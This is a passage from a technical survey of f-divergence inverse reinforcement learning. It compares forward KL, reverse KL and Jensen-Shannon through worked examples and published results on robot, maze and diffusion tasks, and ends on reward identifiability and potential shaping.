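At a weight of 0.01, a learned reward limited to ±10 can add or subtract at most 0.1 per step, while the 2020 HalfCheetah expert earned about 12 per step, so the policy was learning almost entirely from the true reward. Since 0.01 was the smallest weight tried, a smaller one might have done better. The experiment tests how well f-IRL's reward works as a supplement to the true reward, not pure imitation or retraining.

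A method can imitate from states alone without leaving any reward behind. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, represent each state by a list of learned features, φ(s). They estimate the discounted totals of these features that the expert and the learner collect over a run, ψ_E and ψ_π. The policy then improves on the score

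φ(s) · (ψ_E − ψ_π),

which is high for states whose features the learner collects too little of. There is no discriminator, but the score depends on the current policy just as GAIL's does, and it is zero everywhere when the totals match.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, with one demonstration and ten seeds. Its average return, scaled between a random policy and the expert, was 16% above that of its competitors. The competitors included three state-only adversarial methods and two methods that also used the expert's actions, but f-IRL was not among them. The result measures only imitation, because there is no fixed reward for training a new policy.

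The experiments use tasks that always last 1,000 steps because of known biases in learned rewards. If a fall ends the run, a reward that is positive everywhere encourages the robot to stay upright, and one that is negative everywhere encourages it to fall. The standard versions of Hopper, Walker2d and Ant end after a fall. f-IRL's theorem assumes runs of equal length, where adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal policy. In a task that can end early, adding a constant can affect whether a retrained policy stays upright, so part of a good retraining score may come from the reward's overall level.

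Some newer work uses retraining as the main test of a learned reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns a reward from recorded data without alternating between reward and policy updates. On a maze task and a simulated kitchen, the reward is tested by training a soft actor-critic policy on it and running that policy in the original environment. On two harder manipulation tasks, the reward is tested instead on whether it distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. The baselines include AIRL and maximum likelihood IRL, but not f-IRL.

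## Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon compared

If some available reward makes the state distributions match exactly, the same rewards minimize forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon. The choice between them then changes only the path of learning, as in the example with three buttons.

The choice of divergence changes which reward is optimal only when no available reward gives an exact match. A match may be impossible because the reward function is too simple to describe what the expert does, or because the dynamics rule the target out, as they did for some targets on the grid. A soft-optimal policy also always takes poor actions with some probability, and with bounded rewards and a high temperature it may take them often. Finally, a few demonstrations may contain accidents that no policy would repeat on average.

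The difference is usually described in terms of modes, which are regions where a distribution is concentrated, surrounded by states it seldom reaches. When a learner cannot match a target with two modes, forward KL tends to make it spread over both and whatever lies between them (mode-covering), while reverse KL tends to make it concentrate on one (mode-seeking).

Forward and reverse KL penalize a missing mode differently. Suppose the expert spends a fraction q of its time in a region that the learner never enters. Forward KL is then infinite, but reverse KL can be as low as −log(1 − q), which is 0.11 when q = 0.1 and 0.69 when q = 0.5.

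Reverse KL penalizes a learner for collapsing onto one mode. The terms for the abandoned states are zero, but the learner must visit other states more often, which raises their terms. *TMPO* (2026), a method for training diffusion models, instead describes this collapse as free of penalty. Pinsker's inequality, which limits the error in any state's share to √(KL/2), holds for both directions of KL, although the paper presents it as a guarantee that reverse KL cannot offer. A reverse KL close to zero therefore also rules out the loss of a large mode, and forward and reverse KL treat modes differently only while they are far from zero.

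### Three states and one parameter

An agent chooses once among three states, numbered −1, 0 and 1, with α = 1. The expert chooses them with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, so it nearly always goes to one end or the other. The reward r(x) = θx can favour the right end or the left end, but not both.

| θ | Learner's shares | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
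| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.681 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 0.630 | 0.664 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 | 1.366 | 0.648 | 0.371 |

Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon are both lowest at θ = 0, where the learner visits all three states equally. Reverse KL has a shallow peak there and two equally low minima near θ = ±2.07, where the learner spends about 0.88 of its time at one end. Which minimum gradient descent finds depends on where θ starts and on noise.

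Suppose the middle state is a tree and the two end states are ways around it. At θ = 0 every state has the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them and hits the tree in a third of its runs. At θ = 2 the reward favors going right, and the agent hits the tree in 12% of runs, still six times the expert's rate.

The reward at θ = 2 is a very poor description of the expert, though. It is higher at the tree than on the left-hand route, which the expert took about 25 times as often as it hit the tree. If the right-hand route were blocked, a new policy trained on this reward would drive into the tree 88% of the time.

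The problem is in the reward function, and adding the right feature to it helps more than any choice of divergence. With r(x) = θx², setting θ = 3.2 reproduces the expert exactly, so all three divergences are zero.

Reverse KL is not always mode-seeking either. In this example, its minimum moves away from θ = 0 only if each end is more than e³ (about 20) times as common as the middle, and here the ratio is 24.5. If the expert's shares were 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, reverse KL would also be lowest at θ = 0.

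If the expert never visits the middle, reverse KL is infinite for every finite θ, because a soft-optimal learner always has some chance of going there. An implementation has to replace the expert's zero probability there with a small number. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains language models to match target distributions, smooths its targets for this reason. It also smooths them for Jensen-Shannon, because the reward derived from that divergence is unbounded even though the divergence itself is bounded.

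The amount of smoothing can determine where the learner spends its time. For example, when an expert splits its time evenly between the two ends and smoothing gives the middle a share of 1%, reverse KL puts the learner at one end about 97% of the time. If smoothing gives the middle 5%, reverse KL makes the learner indifferent between all three states.

### Which states drive the gradient

Each state affects the gradient through h_f(u), where u is the density ratio at that state. A ratio of 100 means that the learner visits the state 100 times too rarely, and a ratio of 0.01 means that it visits the state 100 times too often.

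| | u = 100 | u = 0.01 | u = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −100 | −0.01 | −0.0001 |
| Reverse KL | −3.6 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon (doubled) | −4.6 | −0.01 | −0.0001 |

Only the differences along a row affect the gradient. Under forward KL, neglected states outweigh all others. Reverse KL weights neglected and overused states about equally. Jensen-Shannon behaves like reverse KL at high ratios and like forward KL at low ones.

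Forward KL still lowers the reward of overused states, because −0.01 is above the learner's average of −1. But it hardly distinguishes states the expert seldom visits from states the expert almost never visits, and that may be the important distinction for a robot near a cliff edge.

Suppose the expert divides its time equally between regions A and B, while the learner spends only 0.5% of its time in B. Each run has one step and α = 1. The gradient with respect to B's reward is −0.495 for forward KL, −0.026 for reverse KL and −0.021 for Jensen-Shannon. All three raise B's reward, but forward KL raises it about 19 times as fast as reverse KL.

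Those large values also make forward KL's estimates noisy. Across the learner's runs, h_f has a standard deviation of about 7 under forward KL, compared with 0.4 under reverse KL and 0.3 under Jensen-Shannon. In this small example, the noise grows in proportion to the signal, so forward KL's relative error is no larger than the others'. In 95% of batches of ten runs, no run reaches B and all three estimates are zero. If one run reaches B, each estimate is about 18 times its true value.

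When a single reward network covers many states, one visit to a state with u = 100 can outweigh the rest of a forward KL update, including corrections unrelated to that state. Under reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, the same visit counts about as much as a few ordinary ones.

### Returning to a region the learner has left

In the 1,000-room example, an estimate from ten of the learner's own runs usually missed the room that the expert visits. Such an estimate can also miss a mode that the learner used to visit.

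Go back to the three states and suppose the learner has reached θ = 2, so that it visits the left end in only 1.6% of runs. The exact forward KL gradient is 0.85, and a descent step moves θ back towards zero. Now estimate it from ten runs, using the true density ratios:

- In about 15% of batches, at least one run goes left. The estimate is then typically about 5, which has the right sign.
- In about 24%, every run goes right and the estimate is zero.
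- In the remaining 61%, the runs include only the middle and the right end. The estimate is slightly negative, so the update sends the learner further right.

The estimates are right on average, apart from a small correction for the batch size, but most individual updates move θ in the wrong direction or not at all. As θ rises, visits to the left end become rarer. If they stop, forward KL cannot recover that mode from the learner's own runs.

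*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a related difficulty with language models. Standard reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs corresponds to reverse KL, which needs only samples from the learner, but the paper calls forward KL intractable in that setting. In place of forward KL, it compares the learner with the target only within a group of sampled answers, using squared error for numerical stability.

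On the three states, mixing in ten expert runs, as Ni and colleagues do on the walking tasks, would almost certainly bring back the left end. But the unweighted mixture also changes what reverse KL does. These are the exact gradients at θ = 2, where a positive value lowers θ:

| | Learner's runs only | Half learner, half expert |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.85 | 10.9 |
| Reverse KL | −0.002 | 1.4 |
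| Jensen-Shannon (doubled) | 0.06 | 1.1 |

With the learner's runs alone, reverse KL is almost at its minimum and θ barely moves. With the mixture, the update lowers θ from any positive starting value back to 0, so it is mode-covering even though the reverse KL objective is mode-seeking.

This is one small example, and nobody seems to have checked whether the same thing happens on a robot. Still, the "reverse KL" results on the walking tasks all used the mixture, so they may be weak evidence about reverse KL itself.

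### The case for reverse KL

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, by Liyiming Ke and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for mode-seeking. In their example, an expert steers left or right around a tree with equal probability, but the learner's policy is a single bell curve with a fixed width, so it cannot represent both choices. If the learner tries to cover both, it drives into the tree, while if it settles on one, it does something the expert has shown to be safe.

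Ke and colleagues compared the divergences by listing every available policy and calculating its divergence from the expert exactly. In one test, the expert picks actions a and b equally often and never picks c. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or use a mixed policy that picks a and b with probability ε each and c otherwise. Reverse KL is lowest for always picking a or always picking b, while forward KL is lowest for the mixed policy. Jensen-Shannon agrees with one or the other depending on ε.

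For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the switch occurs at ε = 1/4. Minimizing this divergence therefore selects the mixed policy even when that policy picks c, which the expert never does, in up to half of its choices. This is a poor result if c is the tree.

The results were similar on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while the best policies under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon fell between the routes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) applies a milder version of the argument to language models, suggesting mode-seeking when the aim is to copy some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others.

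The argument for mode-seeking assumes that matching any one mode is enough, which is reasonable when the modes are alternative ways of doing a job. But state marginals pool all the time steps of all the runs, so they do not show whether two modes are alternative routes or two stages of every run. For example, an expert that fetches parts from a shelf and fits them at a bench spends its time in both places, and a learner that stays at the shelf does not finish the job.

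The argument is also about policies. A policy that always goes right may be enough for someone who wants only a policy, but someone who wants to reuse the reward would get one that assigns a low value to going left.

Reverse KL accepts unnormalised targets. It also penalises a learner more heavily the further it moves into states that the expert avoids, which is useful if those states are dangerous.

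### Results on Reacher, the point mass and Ant

Ni and colleagues tried two target distributions for the position of the Reacher arm's fingertip. One is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, centred 0.21 from the arm's base. The other is an equal mixture of two such Gaussians, at the same distance from the base and about six standard deviations apart. Because the second target has two modes, it could in principle show whether a learner loses one.

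The arm cannot reach all of either target distribution. It is 0.21 long, so each Gaussian is centred on the edge of its reach, with about 55% of the probability outside. The time the arm spends moving into place also counts toward its state distribution. The choice of divergence should matter under these conditions.

The published results are curves of estimated forward and reverse KL during training. The forward KL version of f-IRL beat the rival methods on forward KL, and the Jensen-Shannon version beat them on reverse KL. Ni and colleagues do not report how the arm divided its time between the two goals. That division would have been more informative than the curves, because a learner could match one goal perfectly, ignore the other, and still have a reverse KL of only about 0.69.

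The policy network may also limit what this experiment can show. It outputs a single bell curve over actions, squashed to fit the allowed range, but a soft-optimal policy for two goals may need two peaks. Soft actor-critic fits the bell curve by maximising reward plus entropy, which is the same as minimising a reverse KL to the soft-optimal action probabilities. The policy can therefore drop a goal even if the reward favours both equally.

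Ni and colleagues use the point-mass experiment to illustrate mode-covering and mode-seeking. A point moves in a four-by-four square, and the target is a single Gaussian at the centre with a standard deviation of 0.5. They plot the rewards learned with forward and reverse KL and say that these show the expected behaviours.

The target had only one peak, so this experiment can't show whether any of the divergences makes the learner miss a second mode. All the methods also brought both divergences close to zero, so the learners ended up with nearly the same state distribution. The plots do show that different-looking rewards can produce similar behaviour. In a larger room with a uniform target, the three divergences gave similar rewards, all of which rose with distance from the starting corner.

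On the walking tasks, the three versions of f-IRL scored within 0.02 of one another on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, as shares of the expert's return from one demonstration. Ant is the exception. The expert's return there was about 5,900, and the learners' returns over three seeds were:

| Expert trajectories | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,860 ± 303 | 3,707 ± 2,278 | 4,590 ± 1,091 |
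| 4 | 4,862 ± 452 | 4,815 ± 376 | 4,745 ± 349 |
| 16 | 4,971 ± 287 | 4,814 ± 362 | 4,342 ± 1,297 |

With one trajectory, forward KL scores 1,153 higher than reverse KL, but the standard error of that difference is about 1,300. The most likely explanation for the gap is one failed reverse KL run, since two runs near 5,000 and one near 1,100 would produce almost exactly the reverse KL figures, and an ant that stands still gets about 1,000. With four trajectories the gap nearly disappears, and with 16, Jensen-Shannon has the wide spread instead.

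This comparison doesn't show whether any of the divergences loses modes, because the Ant expert is a single trained policy that runs forward, and one demonstration of it contains one way of running. Forward KL gave the steadiest results on this task, which is useful for choosing a default, but three seeds are too few to rely on.

### Forward and reverse KL in adversarial imitation

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu set out to test whether mode-seeking explains why adversarial imitation beats behaviour cloning, which minimises a forward KL between action distributions. They hypothesised that reverse KL is better when data are scarce, because the learner's trajectories should be likely for the expert but need not include everything the expert did.

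Their general method, f-MAX, does not work for forward KL, so they built a variant called FAIRL. Both match the frequencies of state-action pairs rather than states. The table gives average returns over three seeds when the robots sample their actions from the policy:

| Task | Reverse KL, 4 trajectories | Forward KL, 4 trajectories | Reverse KL, 32 trajectories | Forward KL, 32 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
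| HalfCheetah | 7,377 | 7,453 | 7,061 | 7,522 |
| Ant | 4,598 | 5,525 | 4,406 | 5,442 |
| Walker | 3,846 | 4,225 | 4,284 | 4,764 |
| Hopper | 2,561 | 3,061 | 2,524 | 3,415 |

Forward KL is ahead in every row. When the robots take the policy's most likely action instead, forward and reverse KL are about level on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Both beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin, so the direction of the KL cannot be the main reason adversarial methods do better. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu attribute their advantage to matching the expert's states. They say that either version can win with enough tuning, and that a proper test of mode-seeking needs experts with several modes.

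There is a further reason not to read these scores as a contest between divergences. An adversarial method freezes the density ratio, turns it into a reward and trains the policy on that. To reduce a divergence, the reward should rank states by −h_f(u), the rate at which the divergence falls as the learner spends more time there. For reverse KL, f-MAX does this, with a reward of log u. FAIRL uses −u log u:

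| Density ratio u | −h_f, forward KL | FAIRL's reward | −h_f, reverse KL (without constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −461 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2 | −1.39 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −4.6 |

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu justify FAIRL's reward, −u log u, by showing that its average under the learner is minus the forward KL. But the ratio u changes when the policy changes, and holding the reward fixed during a policy step ignores that change. Suppose the expert splits its time equally between two states and the learner splits it 0.6 to 0.4. FAIRL's reward is 0.15 for the state the learner visits too often and −0.28 for the one it visits too rarely, so a policy step would widen the gap.

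Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu noticed the odd shape and interpreted it as covering the expert's distribution from the outside in. It is unclear why FAIRL trained so well in their tests.

FAIRL, the forward KL method, did much worse in a later comparison. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) compared the three divergences with identical settings, ten demonstrations and 16 seeds on five simulated robots and a set of small arcade games. FAIRL did poorly on both. Reverse KL was slightly ahead of Jensen-Shannon on the robots but did poorly on the games, probably because its mostly negative rewards encourage an agent to end the game early.

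Chirra and colleagues attribute FAIRL's poor results to its reward, which falls without limit as the log ratio rises. Their measurements suggest another problem. With two other reward functions, many of the log ratios during training lay between −1 and 0, where FAIRL's reward falls as the ratio rises and so ranks state-action pairs in the wrong order. In either case, the weakness is in FAIRL's reward, and f-IRL's forward KL gradient does not share it.

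They also had a language model search for better reward functions. The best of about 200 candidates, which stays between 0 and 1, beat the divergence-based rewards on most measures, although it does not correspond to any valid f-divergence. In practice, keeping the reward bounded and well scaled may matter more than which divergence it comes from.

Ke and colleagues also compared reverse KL with Jensen-Shannon on simulated robots. Reverse KL reached higher returns on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two were similar on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. Both methods kept getting stuck, so the researchers mixed in the true reward with a weight of 0.2. They acknowledge that their experts were trained policies with a single mode. The advantage they found on the small problems therefore remains untested on robots.

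### Tests on state distributions

*f-Policy Gradients* directly compares divergences on state visits, in three mazes with three seeds each. The learner has to match a distribution concentrated on a goal. The highest success rates came from KL(learner || goal), which the paper labels FKL but which is reverse KL in the terms used here.

Reverse KL equals minus the average log density of the target at the learner's states, minus the entropy of the learner's state marginal, so lowering it also rewards spreading out, even though reverse KL is usually seen as narrow. Before the learner has found the goal, the target density is tiny in every state it visits, and the entropy term pushes it toward new ones. Forward KL's h_f is close to zero in all the visited states and gives almost no guidance. The paper leaves goals with several modes to future work.

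Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu tested reverse KL on state distributions with several modes, using a point mass and hand-drawn targets. They report that the trained policies matched these complicated shapes, as expected if a policy can produce the target distributions. This shows that reverse KL need not drop a mode. They did not run forward KL on the same targets.

Some newer work moves further towards mode-seeking. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) uses a network to encode the learner's and expert's states, then rewards the learner for staying close to its nearest neighbours among the expert's states. This approximately minimises the cross-entropy, which is reverse KL without the entropy term. On the three states above, cross-entropy keeps falling as θ grows, so the learner would always go to the same end. Any spread across states has to come from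 the encoding or a separate entropy bonus.

The clearest recent evidence on lost modes comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to draw samples from mixtures of 40, 80 and 120 Gaussians, given only a formula for the density. On 120 modes, the paper's forward KL method reached a Wasserstein distance of 5.1 from the target. The best competing method reached 9.2, and a method related to reverse KL, which visibly missed modes, reached 27.9.

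Their method also estimates forward KL from the learner's past samples, using importance weights. On the 40-mode target, removing the weights roughly doubled the distance, from 2.2 to 4.3. f-IRL mixes learner and expert trajectories without such weights. The result does not carry over directly to f-IRL, because a sampler can place a point anywhere in one step, while a robot has to travel there.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon for matching an agent's state marginal to that of an expert with several modes. A first test could use the two-goal Reacher task, which takes little compute. It would require recording the time spent at each goal, running many seeds and leaving out the expert mixture.

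## Target distributions written by hand

The f-IRL gradient depends on the expert only through its state marginal, ρ_E(s), so no expert is needed. A person can write down how often each state should occur and train a learner to match that distribution. Ni and colleagues suggest a Gaussian centred on the goal for reaching tasks, as in their Reacher experiment, and a uniform density for exploration. For safety, the density can be low in states the robot should avoid.

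A formula also has values where nobody has collected data. Suppose the target is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 along a line, and the learner is still 1.0 away from its centre. The log density there is 200 below its peak, compared with 162 below at a distance of 0.9. Reverse KL uses the log density, so it strongly favours the closer position, whereas a classifier with the usual limit on its logit would score both positions the same.

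### A density known only up to a constant

People usually write a density as relative weights g(s), such as 1 for ordinary floor and 0.001 near a ledge. Converting these weights to probabilities requires dividing by their total, Z, an integral over all states that may be very hard to compute. Reverse KL does not require Z. Using g instead of ρ_E = g/Z shifts h_f by log Z in every state, so every run's total shifts by the same T log Z and the covariance does not change.

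For the other two divergences, a wrong total acts like the unequal sample sizes discussed for the classifier. It rescales the forward KL gradient and changes the direction of the Jensen-Shannon gradient. For forward KL, a fixed Z would make little difference because Ni and colleagues update the reward with Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. For Jensen-Shannon, h_f becomes −log(1 + Zu), which behaves like reverse KL when Z is very large and like forward KL when Z is very small. An exact match is still a solution, but if no exact match is possible, the wrong total can change which reward is best.

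### Low density is not a ban

Suppose a robot makes one choice at the start of a ten-step run. It can stay on the near side of a road throughout, or spend one step on the road and nine on the far side. The target gives each side a weight of 1/2 and the road a small weight ε. These are the shares of runs that cross when each divergence is at its minimum:

| Weight on the road, ε | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
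|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 43% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 27% | 50% |
| 10⁻¹² | 9% | 50% |

Forward KL averages over the target's states, so a state with almost no weight has almost no influence. If the road has weight ε, reverse KL penalizes time spent there by log(1/ε), which grows slowly as ε shrinks. Choosing between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² therefore means tuning a penalty, which writing the density by hand was supposed to avoid. A weight of exactly zero doesn't help, because reverse KL is then infinite for every soft-optimal policy.

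### Targets that no policy can reach

No policy can match the road target, because the agent has to spend time on the road to reach the far side. The learner can at best find the reachable distribution with the lowest divergence, and there may be no best reward that produces it.

If the target on the two-by-two board puts all its weight on G, forward KL is −log of the weight the learner puts on G. With a reward of θ on G, it falls from 0.63 at θ = 0 to 0.37 at θ = 1 and 0.30 at θ = 3, approaching but never reaching 0.29. Training would keep raising θ until θ reached the network's output limit or someone stopped the run. The final size of the reward would therefore depend on that limit or the stopping time, not on the target.

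*f-Policy Gradients* proves that when a target puts all its weight on one goal state, the best reachable distribution still belongs to an optimal policy. Under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, the divergence depends only on the share of time the learner spends at the goal and falls as that share rises. The proof does not cover reverse KL, which is infinite if the learner spends any time outside the goal state.

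The paper works around the zeros by replacing them with a small ε, but this changes the target. In a maze with 1,000 cells besides the goal and ε = 0.001, those cells together have as much weight as the goal, so a policy that matched the target perfectly would spend half its time away from the goal.

### State marginal matching

f-IRL takes its matching problem from Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*. They wanted a policy that explores well before anyone has chosen a task, and they minimise reverse KL from a written target p*(s). This is the same as maximising the average, over the learner's states, of

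log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s),

where ρ_π is the policy's state marginal. This is the log density ratio, and like GAIL's score it changes whenever the policy does. Lee and colleagues therefore replace ρ_π with a separate density model, q. For any q, the average of log p* − log q equals the original objective plus KL(ρ_π || q), so the q that makes this average smallest is ρ_π itself. The problem becomes a game in which the density model tries to lower the average and the policy tries to raise it.

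Simply alternating between updating the policy and updating the density model can produce a cycle. Suppose there are two rooms and the target assigns each a probability of one half. If the policy goes left, the density model learns that the left room is common, which makes the right room the better choice. The policy then switches to the right room, the density model adjusts, and the left room becomes the better choice again.

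Lee and colleagues solve this with fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. The output is also an average, in that the agent picks one of its past policies at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. In the two-room example, half of those policies go left and half go right, so together they match the target even though no single policy does.

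Once the average matches the target, log p* − log q is zero in both rooms, so no reward is left, as with GAIL. f-IRL can solve the same example with a single policy, because a soft-optimal policy with equal rewards visits each room half the time.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on a simulated gripper that moves a block around a table. When they later used it to find unknown goal positions, it needed a quarter as many episodes as the next-best method to reach the same success rate. Without the averaging, it did only about as well as that method. They also tried a target distribution that favoured the left half of the table. Their method got about twice as close to this target as soft actor-critic did, but no method matched the target exactly.

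They also derive a target for when the goal is unknown but some goals are more likely than others. Making the target proportional to the square root of each goal's probability minimises an upper bound on the expected number of runs needed to reach the goal. With two separate goals of probability 0.8 and 0.2, the best target is 2/3 and 1/3, which gives a bound of 1.8 runs. Copying the probabilities or splitting the target evenly gives a bound of 2.

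### Changing the policy directly

*f-Policy Gradients* and *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* skip the reward and adjust the policy's parameters directly, making actions more likely when they lead to states that lower the divergence.

In *f-Policy Gradients*, a hand-written target distribution can reproduce a familiar distance-based reward. If the target density is proportional to exp(−distance² from the goal), minimising reverse KL is equivalent to maximising the expected negative squared distance plus the entropy of the state marginal. In mazes where the start and goal were far apart, the method succeeded more often than GAIL, whose discriminator gives little guidance when the learner's states do not overlap with the goal distribution.

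The diffusion paper applies the method to image generation. It keeps the trained model fixed and learns a policy that chooses the settings for the noise-removal steps, which the user would otherwise have to choose. A state is the current image and its noise level. The target at each noise level comes from real images with noise added, but the researchers set each level's weight by hand.

They trained policies to choose how strongly to steer towards an image class, how much extra noise to inject, and when to return to a noisier stage. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain photographs of many kinds of object, and FFHQ contains faces.

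| Setting and dataset | Baseline | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, CIFAR-10 | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.38 |
| Steering, FFHQ | 3.11 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| Extra noise, CIFAR-10 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| Extra noise, FFHQ | 2.56 | 2.53 | 2.49 |
| Extra noise, ImageNet | 2.12 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| Returning, CIFAR-10 | 3.42 | 3.18 | 3.21 |
| Returning, FFHQ | 2.60 | 3.04 | 3.07 |
| Returning, ImageNet | 3.01 | 2.96 | 2.92 |

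The learned policies mostly match the baselines in quality, and their clearest gain is in speed. On ImageNet, the returning policies ran the diffusion model about 52 times per image, compared with 350 for the baseline. Training took a ninth as much compute as trying 512 combinations of three settings, but more than twice as much as trying 25 combinations of two.

In all eight rows, forward KL had higher recall, a measure of how much of the real images' variety the model reproduces. Reverse KL had higher precision, the share of generated images that look real, in six rows and tied in the other two. The differences were small, at most 1.4 percentage points, but they agree with the theory that forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking. This is the closest published test of the two directions on a target with many modes, although an image sampler does not have to travel between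 modes as a robot does.

Skipping the reward avoids retraining a policy after every change of reward. Random transitions cause no problems, because the gradient of a trajectory's log-probability contains only terms from the policy. The policy also need not be soft-optimal, so on the two-by-two board it could learn to go straight to G every time and spend 3/4 of its steps there, which no finite reward achieved.

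The main drawback is that only the written target can be reused. *f-Policy Gradients* reports that its training signal performed poorly as a reward for a standard reinforcement learner. Someone who changes the robot, or wants to combine the behaviour with another task, has to repeat the matching. Policy training also needs fresh runs, while f-IRL's soft actor-critic can learn from old ones. In the diffusion work, reusing old runs with importance weights made training unstable until the size of each policy update was limited.

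### A learned reward as an exploration aid

Ni and colleagues tested whether a reward learned from a hand-written target distribution can help with a later task. A point starts in one corner of a six-by-six room and has 30 steps to reach a tiny region in the opposite corner, worth 1. Similar regions in the other two corners are worth 0.1. Without the learned reward, soft actor-critic always learned to go to one of the 0.1 regions.

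The first target given to f-IRL was uniform over the whole room. No policy can match it exactly. The point moves at most 1 in each direction per step, so its first counted position always lies in the unit square next to the start. At least 1/30 of the steps therefore fall in that square, slightly more than its 1/36 share of the room.

They then added the learned reward, r, to the task reward in the form

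λ( γ r(s′) − r(s) ),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength. This pays the agent for moving to a state with a higher learned reward and charges it for moving back. Over a run of T steps, the discounted payments add up to λ( γᵀ r(s_T) − r(s₀) ), because everything in between cancels. In a task without a time limit, the first term shrinks to zero and the second is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy doesn't change. The soft-optimal policy doesn't change either, since Q and V both fall by λr(s). The extra payments affect only how quickly the agent learns.

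With a limit of 30 steps and the common setting γ = 0.99, γ³⁰ is 0.74, so the last term is not negligible. This guarantee still holds if training treats the time limit as an interruption and counts the value of continuing past it. If training treats the limit as the true end of the episode, the agent earns a bonus for finishing where the learned reward is high.

Ni and colleagues show the results as heat maps over λ and the temperature α, without listing the returns. The f-IRL rewards led to high returns over a wider range of settings than the other methods' rewards did. But the learned rewards increase with distance from the start, and the goal is in the farthest corner, so they happen to guide the agent toward it. A goal in the middle of the room would have been a fairer test of a reward meant for general exploration.

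In the comparison described earlier, Malomgré and Simoens instead added λr(s) directly to the task reward, which can change the optimal policy. If one state has a task reward of 0.1 and another has only a learned reward of 1, any λ above 0.1 makes the second state a better place to stay. They learned the f-IRL reward from five demonstrations rather than from a written density. The table shows average returns over five seeds, with f-IRL at its best weight. The last column uses random network distillation, a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

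| Task | Best λ | Task reward alone | With f-IRL reward | With novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 78 ± 15 | 329 ± 17 | 98 ± 29 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 3,459 ± 127 | 3,464 ± 91 | 3,181 ± 330 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 4,353 ± 916 | 4,580 ± 474 | 4,450 ± 778 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 10,125 ± 657 | 10,996 ± 496 | 10,492 ± 529 |
| Ant | 0.01 | 2,807 ± 1,149 | 3,454 ± 663 | 4,018 ± 771 |

Only the gain on Swimmer is clear. The Swimmer expert earns 360 per run, or about 0.36 per step if a run lasts the usual 1,000 steps. At λ = 1, a learned reward of up to 10 per step can easily outweigh that, so the agent may mostly be imitating the expert. The gain on HalfCheetah is about 2.4 standard errors, without correcting for the choice of the best weight. On Ant, the f-IRL reward may have helped, but the novelty bonus did better on average without any demonstrations.

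## Which rewards a matched state distribution can identify

A reward can pass the retraining test and still be wrong, because many rewards can lead to the same behaviour in the original environment but very different behaviour once the dynamics change. Transfer, which means training a policy on the learned reward under new dynamics, therefore depends on how much the expert's behaviour narrows down the reward.

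### Potential shaping

The best-known ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ni and colleagues used to add their exploration reward to a task. Choose any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The soft-optimal policy stays the same, so no set of demonstrations can tell r from r′.

As Kang sets out, two rewards on state-action pairs have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term, with Φ(s′) averaged over the next states that the dynamics allow. This still leaves a large ambiguity. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study runs of fixed length in which the reward may also change from step to step. In that setting, one can choose any soft value for each state at each step and solve for a reward that fits the policy, which leaves 640 free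 numbers on an eight-by-eight grid with ten-step runs.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives a small example of how a shaped reward can fail. From state S, button a leads to state A and button b leads to state B. The only move from A or B is back to S. The true reward is +1 for each step taken from A, −1 from B, and 0 from S, so the expert keeps pressing a.

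With γ = 1, shaping can move these rewards one step earlier. Pressing a then gives a reward of 1, pressing b gives −1, and going back to S gives 0. The expert's behaviour fits this reward equally well. But if someone swaps the buttons, so that a leads to B, an agent trained on the shaped reward will still press a. Each round trip will score 1 under the shaped reward but −1 under the true one.

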